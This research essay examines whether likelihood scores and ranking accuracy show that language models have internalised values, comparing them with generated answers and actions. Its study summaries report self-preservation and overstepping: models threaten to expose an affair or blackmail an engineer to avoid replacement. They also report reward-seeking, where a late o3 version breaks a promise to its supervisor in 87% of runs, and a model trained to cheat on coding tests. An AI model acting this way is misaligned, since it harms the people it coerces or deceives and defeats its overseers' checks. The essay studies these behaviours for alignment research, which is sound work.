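At temperature 1, this sum is exactly the share of the model's responses that express the action. But nobody can list every wording of an open-ended answer, so researchers score one or two wordings or estimate the sum by sampling. When they score only one or two, the worse answer's wording can have a higher likelihood than the better answer's, even if the model nearly always writes the better answer, as with Jupiter and Saturn in the toy example.

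When the prompts differ as well, a disagreement can also come from the change of format. Researchers have several ways to limit this:

- **Option order.** Researchers swap the lettered options and average the results, as they do in grammar tests. *Rule vs.Consequence* (2026) avoids letters altogether. It compares the total probability of "Acceptable" and "Yes" with that of "Unacceptable" and "No", although a general tendency to say yes would then count as moral approval.
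- **Question wording.** *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* averages over several forms of the same question.
- **Sampling.** At temperature 0, the letter a model generates is always the letter with the highest probability, as *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning about fables, points out. Perfect agreement is then guaranteed. At temperature 1, a model that gives two letters probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 will generate the less likely one 40% of the time without being inconsistent.
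- **Scale.** *EvalMORAAL* (2025) collects log-probability scores and direct moral ratings from 20 models. It rescales the log-probability differences to run from −1 to 1, so a score of 0 marks the middle of the observed range and needn't mean that the model is indifferent. Such scores can show whether two measures put topics in the same order, but not whether they agree that something is wrong.

The same measure may also give different results when repeated. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 the same questions five times at a temperature of 0.2. More than half of the questions in a task that involved choosing an emoji for a tweet received inconsistent answers. Choosing emojis has little to do with values, but if answers to moral questions vary as much, running each measure only once will produce many disagreements between measures by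 chance.

### Likelihoods of whole answers

Whole answers also differ in length, vocabulary and sentence structure. Brazilek and Dunn (2026), in *Assert, don't describe*, tried to remove these differences from a test of attitudes to animal welfare. They wrote 50 questions, each with one answer that supports animal welfare and one that acknowledges the concern but reaches a different conclusion. The two answers share nearly all their vocabulary about animals and differ in length by 1.3 tokens on average. Brazilek and Dunn compared the answers' length-normalised likelihoods under two base models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B v0.3.

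Both models gave the pro-animal answer the higher likelihood on 48 of the 50 questions. The average lead was 0.77 nats per token for Llama and 0.59 for Mistral. For Llama, this means a typical token in the pro-animal answer was about 2.2 times as probable as one in the other answer.

An earlier experiment by Brazilek and Dunn showed why the vocabulary control matters. They trained models on different kinds of text about animals and measured how well the models then predicted questions about animal welfare. Moral vocabulary and hedging seemed to have strong effects, but these almost disappeared when the training passages shared the same animal-welfare terms, because the models had learned words rather than a position.

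Brazilek and Dunn acknowledge that the pro-animal answers are somewhat more declarative and that the others contain more concessions. A base model could therefore favour the pro-animal answers because plain assertions are more predictable. The same imbalance could explain part of their main result, that training on assertive passages strengthened the pro-animal preference and training on hedged passages weakened it. Hedged training text may simply make concessions more probable. The researchers could separate a preference for pro-animal views from a preference for plain assertions by writing half of the questions so that the pro-animal answer is the one that concedes a point.

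*Histoires Morales* (2025) found a very different result with short stories that can continue with a moral or an immoral action. Base versions of Mistral and of Croissant, a French-English model, gave the moral action the higher likelihood only about half the time in both languages, and normalising by length made almost no difference. Likelihood may measure something else here, since a continuation in which someone behaves badly can be plausible without anyone endorsing it. In the animal-welfare test, the text is an answer to a question, so it is closer to a statement of the model's own position.

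These two comparisons show that base models from the same family can look strongly principled or morally indifferent depending on which texts the researchers score. Neither involves generated answers, so they don't measure how often likelihood and generation agree.

### The same questions scored both ways

In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,800 MMLU questions and told them to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a woman or a refugee. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they recorded the letter the model generated and also computed the log-likelihood of the prompt followed by each of the four letters. These four texts differ only in the letter, so the likelihood method picks the letter with the highest probability after the prompt.

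The table shows the model's accuracy on two moral subjects, with 100 questions each, as an average and a range over 12 personas.

| Subject | Generated letter | Likeliest letter |
|---|---|---|
| Moral disputes | 63.5% (62–66%) | 65.5% (63–68%) |
| Moral scenarios | 35.8% (31–41%) | 37.7% (35–40%) |

The averages are close, but they don't determine how often the methods chose the same letter. On moral disputes, the same averages could occur even if the two methods were both right on only 29% of the questions. Agreement was probably much higher, because the researchers generated answers at a temperature of 0.1. If two letters have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 at a temperature of 1, the model generates the first about nine times as often as the second at 0.1.

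Generation was noisier than likelihood scoring, which can create an apparent bias. On philosophy questions, the model scored 70% as a woman and 63% as a man when it generated its answers, a statistically significant difference, but 67% in both roles when scored by likelihood. The questions and personas were the same, so the disagreement most likely comes from the method. The researchers kept the options in the same shuffled order throughout, so a preference for particular letters would affect both methods alike.

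These questions have official answers, so they test moral knowledge more than values. The task mattered far more than the scoring method. Across four other models, only 2 of 720 comparisons between personas showed a significant difference in exam accuracy after correction for multiple testing. When Sorokovikova and colleagues asked the models what salary a job applicant should request, 111 of 400 comparisons showed a significant difference.

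### From a letter to a harmful action

Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, compare likelihoods with actions in much more detail, though for only one model, Qwen2.5 32B Instruct. They give the model a goal that it can achieve only by causing harm. For example, the model might have to threaten to reveal someone's affair to avoid being permanently replaced. Combining 14 goals with 18 harms gives 252 conflicts.

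In the simplest test, the researchers describe both outcomes in a prompt, label them A and B, and ask the model which it would prefer. They take the difference between the two letters' scores and average it over five wordings and both option orders. They then continue the conversation with an instruction to act, and the model must make a tool call (a command to outside software) either to cause the harm or to decline.

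To learn what follows each answer, they also inserted both letters into the conversation in turn. After the letter for the harmful option, the model took the harmful action in 2,483 of 2,520 responses. After the letter for refusal, it did so in only 71 of 2,520. The action therefore matched the letter 98% of the time. If $w$ is the probability of choosing the harmful letter, the probability of a harmful action in this test is approximately

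$$0.034 + 0.947\,w.$$

This is weaker evidence than it seems that likelihoods predict behaviour. The model always acts after a letter is in the conversation, so it may just be staying consistent with that letter. The predictions improved very little when they also accounted for how strongly the model had originally favoured the harmful option and for the type of goal and harm. This result supports that explanation, because the model apparently followed an inserted letter even when it would rarely have chosen that letter itself.

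A second experiment avoids this problem. Jaipersaud and Creager put 94 of the conflicts into short fictional scenarios, with no earlier answer in the conversation, and varied only the form of the response. Some responses neither caused the harm nor refused, so the table also gives the share of harmful responses with those left out.

| Form of response | Harmful, all responses | Harmful, among those that chose |
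|---|---|---|
| Letter, from token probabilities | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| One sentence of free text | 47.8% | 52.1% |
| Tool call | 73.8% | 84.9% |

The scenarios are the same in every row, so the large differences come from the form of the response. A test that scores only letter answers would badly underestimate how often this model causes harm through tools. The model's tendency to cause harm changes with the format, so no single row reveals a fixed underlying preference. The last row matters most to a developer who gives the model tools. The study reports these rates over all 94 conflicts together, so they don't show how often the letter and the action agree on a particular conflict.

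Letter probabilities from the short prompt may still help to identify the most dangerous conflicts, but they give only a rough ranking of the risks, not their size. Adding the fictional scenario shifted the scores strongly towards refusal but largely preserved their order, with a rank correlation of 0.69. On the researchers' fitted line, a score of +5 in the short prompt (a 99% chance of the harmful letter) corresponds to about −2 in the scenario (12%).

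How refusals are counted matters most when the model works as an agent. In a simulated mailbox, the harmful-action rate was 45.3% when the prompt stated that the harmful action was the only way to protect the goal. It fell to 25.4% when the model had to work this out and to 2.8% when it also had to find the relevant messages. In that last condition, the model neither caused the harm nor refused in 84% of runs, and about one in six of the remaining runs ended in harm. Counting every harmless run as a refusal would have made the model look much more principled than it was.

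### Stated values and behaviour

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models by comparing the general principles they state with their decisions in concrete situations. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) summarises several studies that found substantial gaps between stated and revealed preferences, and one that found a model's apparent consistency depended strongly on how the researchers elicited its values.

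The gap can be modest when the format stays the same. Jaipersaud and Creager also asked Qwen which of two goals would be worse to lose and which of two harmful actions would be more severe. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the answers, which gave every goal $i$ an importance $G_i$ and every harm $j$ a severity $H_j$. They then predicted the model's score for choosing harm in each conflict:

$$D_{ij} \approx \alpha + \beta_G G_i - \beta_H H_j.$$

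This formula explained 56% of the variation in conflicts not used to fit it, although none of the earlier questions had compared a goal with a harm. Goal importance alone explained 23% and harm severity alone 30%. The model's judgements about goals and harms therefore carried over considerably to its choices. Both measurements used single-letter answers, short prompts, several wordings and both option orders, so they are weak evidence of whether the judgements would also predict actions in a long task.

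Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, changed the format much more. They collected 4,941 situations in which someone asks for advice. For each one, they first asked a model whether its advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as security, achievement and tradition. The model then wrote advice twice, once immediately and once after four steps of reasoning. Another model identified which values the advice supported or opposed.

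The table shows how closely the advice matches the stated values on 500 of the situations. The score is a macro-F1, which measures how well the advice reproduces each of the three labels, weighting the labels equally. Random labels would score about 0.30.

| Model | Immediate advice | Advice after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.477 | 0.432 |
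| Qwen3 8B | 0.442 | 0.399 |

Reasoning lowered the score for three of the four models. Rakshit and colleagues conclude that models can appear to reason from principles without acting on them.

The researchers also report the average distance between the two sets of labels, scored as +1, 0 and −1. For GPT-4o's immediate advice on the full dataset, it was 0.168 on a scale where 1 means that every label is reversed. This implies that between 66% of the labels (if every mismatch was a single step) and 83% (if every mismatch was a complete reversal) matched exactly. A score of 0.45 therefore doesn't mean that the advice matched 45% of the stated values.

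Many of the mismatches may also be omissions, because these scores treat a value that the advice doesn't mention as neutral, and a short piece of advice can hardly promote every value that a questionnaire lists. Suppose a model's questionnaire answers support six values and are neutral on the other four, but its advice supports only three of the six and doesn't mention the rest. The distance is 0.15, close to GPT-4o's average, although the advice contradicts none of the answers.

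The same problem affects the comparison between immediate and reasoned advice. GPT-4o often mentioned stimulation, power and achievement in its reasoning and then left them out of its advice. This could be a failure to act on its values, but people also consider things and decide they don't matter enough to mention.

Rakshit and colleagues controlled for several other influences by using temperature 0, keeping explicit mentions of values out of the situations, and checking that different wordings of the values question usually gave the same answers. The automatic judge agreed with human annotators fairly well, with a kappa of about 0.62, but its errors lower every score in the table. The gap between stated values and advice is therefore partly a product of the format. The researchers would need to count omissions and contradictions separately to show how much of the gap comes from the model.

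Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared short and long answers from five families of models with seven to nine billion parameters. For the short answers, models chose between two actions in 1,360 everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, a woman is deciding whether to disclose her health status, which sets honesty and courage against privacy and independence. Nair and Wang used these choices to estimate a strength for each of 301 values, with an algorithm that rates individual players in team games. For the long answers, they told the models to write 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with the values the models preferred most. A value scored higher if it tended to appear earlier.

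The two sets of scores correlated only weakly. Preference tuning improved the match modestly, and even the long answers were inconsistent with one another when the number of arguments changed. The study therefore investigates length, which most value tests ignore.

The weak correlation may still overstate the inconsistency, because noise in either measure lowers a correlation. If two measures have reliabilities $r_1$ and $r_2$, meaning how well each would correlate with a repetition of itself, the observed correlation is about

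$$\rho_{\text{observed}} = \rho_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_1 r_2}.$$

If two measures had a true correlation of 0.9 and reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, their observed correlation would be only 0.49. Nair and Wang generated the long answers repeatedly to measure their consistency, and they suggest that OLMo's low consistency may explain why its long answers correlate weakly with its short ones.

The two scores also measure somewhat different things. Writers may begin with the most obvious argument instead of the most important one, even when told otherwise, so a value that strongly influences a choice may not appear first in an essay. The result is a good reason not to predict long answers from a multiple-choice test, but it is weaker evidence that the models hold different values in the two situations.

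### Separate mechanisms inside the model

Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, looked for the source of such differences in the models' internal activity. They compared values a model expresses without instruction, which they call intrinsic, with values it expresses because a prompt tells it to prioritise them. The experiment is relevant to tests that name a value in the prompt, but it doesn't compare behaviour with stated judgement, because both conditions use generated replies.

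The researchers collected 26,334 opening messages from real conversations and had models such as Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct reply with and without a value instruction. GPT-4o mini labelled each reply as expressing the value or not. For each value in each condition, the researchers calculated a direction by subtracting one group's average internal activity from the other's. Adding this direction to a model's internal activity made it express the value more strongly on questionnaires and in free text, and in languages other than the one used to find the direction.

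The intrinsic and prompted directions partly overlapped. The part unique to the intrinsic direction made the model's wording more varied, while the part unique to the prompted direction made it follow instructions more closely, even in unrelated tasks such as translation and jailbreaking, where a user tries to get past a model's safety training.

The evidence for separate mechanisms is that the separate parts of the two directions have different effects, since noise alone would give even two estimates of the same direction separate parts. But the link between the prompted direction and obedience may come from how the researchers constructed that direction. In the prompted condition, replies that expressed the value had followed the instruction, and replies that didn't express it had mostly failed to. Subtracting one group from the other would capture obedience as well as the value. Han and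 colleagues used 500 different instructions, which reduces the influence of any particular wording but doesn't reduce this problem. To remove it, they could compute the same difference for instructions unrelated to values, such as writing in a certain style, and subtract what the two differences have in common.

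## Does low ranking accuracy show that values are not internalised?

Developers hope that preference tuning gives a model values, such as honesty, and not just a set of habits. Low ranking accuracy seems to count against this. The argument is:

1. A model that has internalised a preference gives preferred responses a higher likelihood than dispreferred ones.
2. Tuned models often don't do this.
3. So tuned models often haven't internalised the preferences in their training data.

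The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Chen and colleagues' measurements support the second premise, but their claim is about rankings, and they don't extend it to values. Whether the first premise is true depends heavily on what "internalised" means.

### Three senses of "internalised"

Saying that a model has internalised honesty could mean that it has a stable disposition to act honestly, that something inside it represents honesty and causes its honest behaviour, or that its honesty carries over to situations unlike its training.

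The most widely held theory of desire defines it as a disposition to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) explains that, in the simplest version, to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. One objection is that a woman who tends to stutter would then desire to stutter. A more careful version says that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. If Janet wants a mango, she will go to the fridge, the shop or a friend, depending on where she thinks the mangoes are. By this standard, a model that starts every answer with "To be honest" only has a verbal tic, because a model that valued honesty would change what it says from one situation to the next to avoid misleading people.

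Valuing something also involves more than one kind of behaviour. According to *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, valuing one's marriage means living a certain way, which includes being disposed to say that one values it. On this account, a model's stated judgements are only part of the evidence that it holds a value.

Dispositional theories require little of a system's internal structure. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that on most of these theories, language agents can have desires. Language agents are language models with added memory and planning. One such agent, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party in a simulated town, invited every resident, asked what activities they would like and used their answers in its plans.

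Representationalists think that beliefs and desires are states inside the system. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that such states explain psychological phenomena that dispositions can't. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) ask whether language models have beliefs and desires, and they examine internal representations separately from dispositions to act.

Finding a representation of honesty in a model isn't enough to show that the model has internalised honesty as a value. As *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out, a system that represents a proposition may have it as a goal, believe it or merely suppose it. A model needs a representation of honesty just to recognise a lie in a novel. To show that the representation guides behaviour, researchers have to change it and see whether the behaviour changes, as Han and colleagues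 did with their value directions.

Of the three senses, carry-over matters most to developers, because they can't train a model on every situation it will meet. The other two don't imply it. A model may be honest in thousands of chat conversations, because of a representation that causes its honesty there, and still deceive people when it uses tools.

### Does internalising a preference require the right ordering?

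The first premise is most plausible for dispositions. A language model acts only by producing tokens, so its dispositions consist of the probabilities it gives to possible responses. If a model is disposed to be honest, its honest responses must have a higher total probability than its dishonest ones.

But a preference pair contains only one preferred response and one rejected response. Suppose a customer asks whether a cake contains nuts, and it does. Before training, a model answers "No." 40% of the time. After training, it does so 2% of the time and otherwise gives one of a vast number of honest warnings, each about 50 tokens long with a likelihood near 10⁻¹⁰. The model now gives the false answer a twentieth as often, but "No." is still more likely than any single honest warning, so its ranking accuracy on such pairs is zero both before and after training. Length normalisation would correct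 the order here, but not if the honest warnings were improbable because of their wording.

A defender of the premise could reply that such distortions should average out over many pairs. To see how far this helps, split the log-likelihood difference between the two responses into a part $v$ that comes from the model's preference and a part $n$ that comes from everything else, such as length and wording:

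$$\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)} = v + n.$$

If $v$ is the same for every pair and $n$ is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the ranking accuracy is $\Phi\big((v+\mu)/s\big)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $x$. Yang and colleagues' figure of 46.7 nats for Llama 3 8B Instruct suggests roughly how large $s$ can be. The table compares a model with no preference to one with a preference of 10 nats, which would make the preferred response about 22,000 times as likely if the two responses were otherwise equal.

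| Mean of other influences | Standard deviation | Ranking accuracy, no preference | Ranking accuracy, 10-nat preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 46.7 nats | 50% | 58% |
| −10 nats | 46.7 nats | 42% | 50% |
| 0 nats | 5 nats | 50% | 98% |

In the first row the distortions average out, but even a very strong preference of 2.3 nats, or about ten to one, would produce a score of only 52%. In the second row they don't average out, because something consistently lowers the likelihood of the preferred response. Length is the obvious candidate, since preferred responses are usually longer, as Chen and colleagues note. Training that created a 10-nat preference would then raise the score only from 42% to 50%, and someone who saw only the 50% would conclude that the model had learned nothing.

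These numbers are only illustrative, because real preferences vary from pair to pair. But they show that the premise is reasonable when the two responses are closely matched, as in the last row, and unreliable for ordinary preference data.

The premise is even weaker for the other two senses of "internalised". A representation of honesty might strongly affect how a model plans its own answer but have little effect on the likelihood it assigns to text written by someone else. A value can also carry over to new situations even if the model still ranks the old training pairs in the wrong order.

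### What the labels say about values

The measurements behind the second premise are sound. Tuned models do score near or below chance on several datasets, but these scores are evidence about whether a model has internalised values only if the raters' choices reflect those values.

In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) combined four preference datasets, including HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, and used a language model to list the values each response expresses. They then selected pairs in which only one response expresses a given value. The table gives six of their 15 values, with shares calculated from their counts.

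| Value | Pairs in which only one response expresses it | Share in which that response was preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 66,509 | 47% |
| Honesty | 31,483 | 45% |
| Creativity | 30,779 | 51% |
| Legality | 8,543 | 52% |
| Deception | 1,780 | 38% |
| Violence | 637 | 36% |

A model that always assigned higher likelihood to the response expressing honesty would order only 45% of the honesty pairs correctly. Low ranking accuracy on these pairs is therefore what we would expect from a model that prioritised honesty above everything else. The labels are somewhat more informative about deception and violence, but far fewer pairs involve them.

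These counts are rough. When people checked a sample, they confirmed the value in 84% of the honesty examples but only 38% of the empathy examples. In 46% of all examples, the annotators disagreed about whether any value was present. Expressing honesty also isn't the same as being honest. A response can express honesty by saying "I don't know", and raters may reasonably prefer one that gives the correct answer.

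Even preference pairs chosen for a single value involve other values. Arora and colleagues used DPO to train models on each value's set of pairs, reversing labels where necessary so that the response with the target value was always preferred. Training for one value also led models to express related values, and sometimes contrasting ones. Training for any of the values they tried made the models more validating and sycophantic.

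One could avoid this problem by dropping honesty and claiming only that models haven't internalised raters' overall preferences. The labels are then relevant by definition, though still noisy. On the Reddit summaries that Rafailov and colleagues used, people agreed with one another 65% of the time. If each rater independently picks the majority's choice with probability $p$, two raters agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which equals 0.65 when $p$ is about 0.77. A model that always ranked the majority's choice higher would match a single rater's label about 77% of the time, or less if $p$ varies between pairs.

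Noise of this size could explain a score of 77% but not 50%, so the second premise holds for raters' overall preferences. But those preferences are mostly about which answer is more useful or better written, so a model that fails to reproduce them may still be honest.

### Three imagined models

The converse claim is that high ranking accuracy shows internalisation. Three imagined models help to test it, again with honesty as the value.

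The ranker, a hypothetical model, gives every honest response in the dataset a likelihood of 10⁻⁵⁰ and every dishonest one 10⁻⁵¹. Nearly all the remaining probability goes to flattering falsehoods that appear in no pair. Its ranking accuracy is therefore 100%, yet it lies to almost every user. It must distinguish honest from dishonest text internally to order the pairs, but that isn't enough to make it write honestly. Razin and colleagues' graph experiment produced a real model similar to this one, except that its perfect ordering was by implicit reward rather than likelihood.

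The writer gives honest answers 95% of the time but ranks most pairs wrongly, because the honest responses in the dataset are long and oddly worded. It is disposed to be honest in the situations where someone has tested it. It is still unknown whether a representation of honesty causes this disposition, or whether the disposition would last in unfamiliar situations. Released chatbots with good win rates and low ranking accuracy resemble the writer more than the other two.

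The judge identifies the honest response 95% of the time when asked, but it writes dishonest responses and orders the pairs wrongly. It resembles a person who sincerely believes in keeping promises but never keeps one. Philosophers disagree about whether such a person wants to keep promises. On a theory that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Socrates, wanting something is the same as thinking it good, so the judge would want to be honest if its verdicts express real beliefs. On the action-based theory, it wouldn't. The blog post *desiring valuing and believing good* (2012) describes valuing as something between a belief and a desire, which would mean that the judge partly values honesty. Developers could use its verdicts to label training data, but they couldn't trust it to be honest with customers.

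Using ranking accuracy to test for internalised values gives priority to the model's likelihood ordering, although that ordering is no more reliable as evidence of its values than its judgements are, and far less reliable than the text it generates. A high score on ordinary pairs is therefore no better evidence that the model has internalised those values than a low score is that it hasn't.

### When ranking accuracy is informative

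The measure is more useful when researchers choose pairs to suit their question. To test whether a model has a disposition, they should use responses that match in length, vocabulary and style and differ only in the value. This reduces $s$, and a model with a strong preference should then score close to 100%. Such pairs are hard to write. Brazilek and Dunn's animal-welfare answers matched well in length and vocabulary, but one side was still more assertive.

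The implicit reward is the better measure of what training changed, even on badly matched pairs. But it doesn't measure what the model now tends to do. A model that was already honest before preference tuning might not change, and one that lied constantly could improve a great deal and still lie most of the time.

Finally, the responses should be ones that the model might write itself. The simplest way to get them is to sample from the model and have people label the samples. For common behaviour, this makes ranking accuracy unnecessary, because the labelled samples already show how often the model is honest. Likelihoods are more useful for rare behaviour. If a model makes a particular threat once in a million responses, a thousand samples will almost certainly miss it, but a single calculation gives its likelihood. That calculation covers only one wording, so the true rate of threats may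 be much higher.

A low score on matched pairs of this kind would be good evidence that a model lacks the disposition. The original argument could then succeed, but only if "internalised" means having that disposition.

### Looking for a value inside the model

Researchers can also look for a representation directly. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) found a direction in the internal activity of Qwen3-8B that tracks value in the reinforcement learning sense of expected success, not moral values. Value is high when the model's current approach seems likely to work.

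They derived the direction from simulated games in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 for each attempt. Using the first paragraph after the player discovered the rule, they subtracted the model's average activity before the dash from its average activity after it. When they added this direction to the model's activity during mathematics problems, the model reconsidered its approach less often and more often said that its answer would be correct.

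They then used DPO to train 50 models to pick a particular word, such as "grapefruit", from lists of four or five. The preferred word had the highest value on its list in 21% of trials before training, which is close to chance, and in 36.2% afterwards, although DPO's loss is computed only from likelihoods. The effect also spread to other tasks. When the researchers told a model to use its preferred word in variable names, it wrote code with fewer comments. The same happened when they raised the word's value directly.

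Preference training can change a model's internal state in ways that affect its behaviour on other tasks, and ranking accuracy wouldn't reveal this. But this state doesn't seem to be the preference itself. Raising the value of an option in the user's list didn't make the model pick it more often. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the axis reflects the model's confidence in its own course, not how desirable the word is. A model that was lying successfully might have a high value on this axis. Han and colleagues' directions are closer to what the representational sense of internalisation requires, because adding them made models express the value itself.

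### Testing whether a value carries over

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested how well training carries over to fictional scenarios in which a model can protect its goal by doing something harmful, such as blackmailing an engineer. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant behaving well in very similar scenarios lowered the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its ethics, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more data to about 1%.

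They then tried data much less like the test, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. Three million tokens of this worked as well as 85 million tokens of the near-copies. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour in a broader automated audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on near-copies of the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Ranking accuracy on pairs from the blackmail scenarios would probably not have shown this difference, since Sonnet 4.5's behaviour in those scenarios was already close to perfect.

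Kutasov and colleagues also asked whether a model might memorise Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, without internalising it. Among the models they trained on documents about the constitution, those that recalled it better also blackmailed less. They take this as a sign that the models had internalised it to some extent. The evidence is limited because the models had received different amounts of this training, and more training could improve recall and behaviour separately. The trained models, and even Opus 4.5, also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think.

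A model may also behave well in a new situation because it expects someone to reward it there. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by training two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's automated grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents swap the two preferences. Both copies then do the same coding task, in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool and can finish only by breaking the promise.

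The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the share of runs in which each copy broke its promise. The models were early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from the same reinforcement-learning run.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

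The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it believed the grader wanted. It matters that the documents set the grader against a second authority, because a model told only about the grader might infer that users wanted the same thing and change its behaviour to please them. The researchers put the beliefs into training documents because models often recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test.

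These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the result doesn't show that safety training fails to instil honesty. It also comes from a single training run. The method worked fairly well on models whose aims the researchers already knew. Models trained to please the grader or OpenAI's leadership nearly always favoured whichever they had been trained to please, but a model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests. A model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests shifted towards the grader's preferred coding style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

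High ranking accuracy doesn't prove that a model has internalised values. A reward-seeking model that learned from raters' choices could order every pair correctly, write good responses and judge well, all because it expects these things to earn reward. It might pass Kutasov and colleagues' tests if it assumed that someone was grading them. The test by Højmark and colleagues could expose it, but a small gap between the two copies doesn't prove good values either, because a model that lied regardless of what the grader wanted would have no gap.

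Neither team measured likelihood orderings, though the promise-breaking task would be well suited to it. At the point of decision, the model either calls the forbidden tool or declines, and it might really do either. Researchers could compare the likelihoods of these two actions in both copies, averaging over the reasoning before them. If declining stayed more likely whichever behaviour the grader was said to reward, that would be much better evidence of internalised honesty than a high score on ordinary preference pairs.
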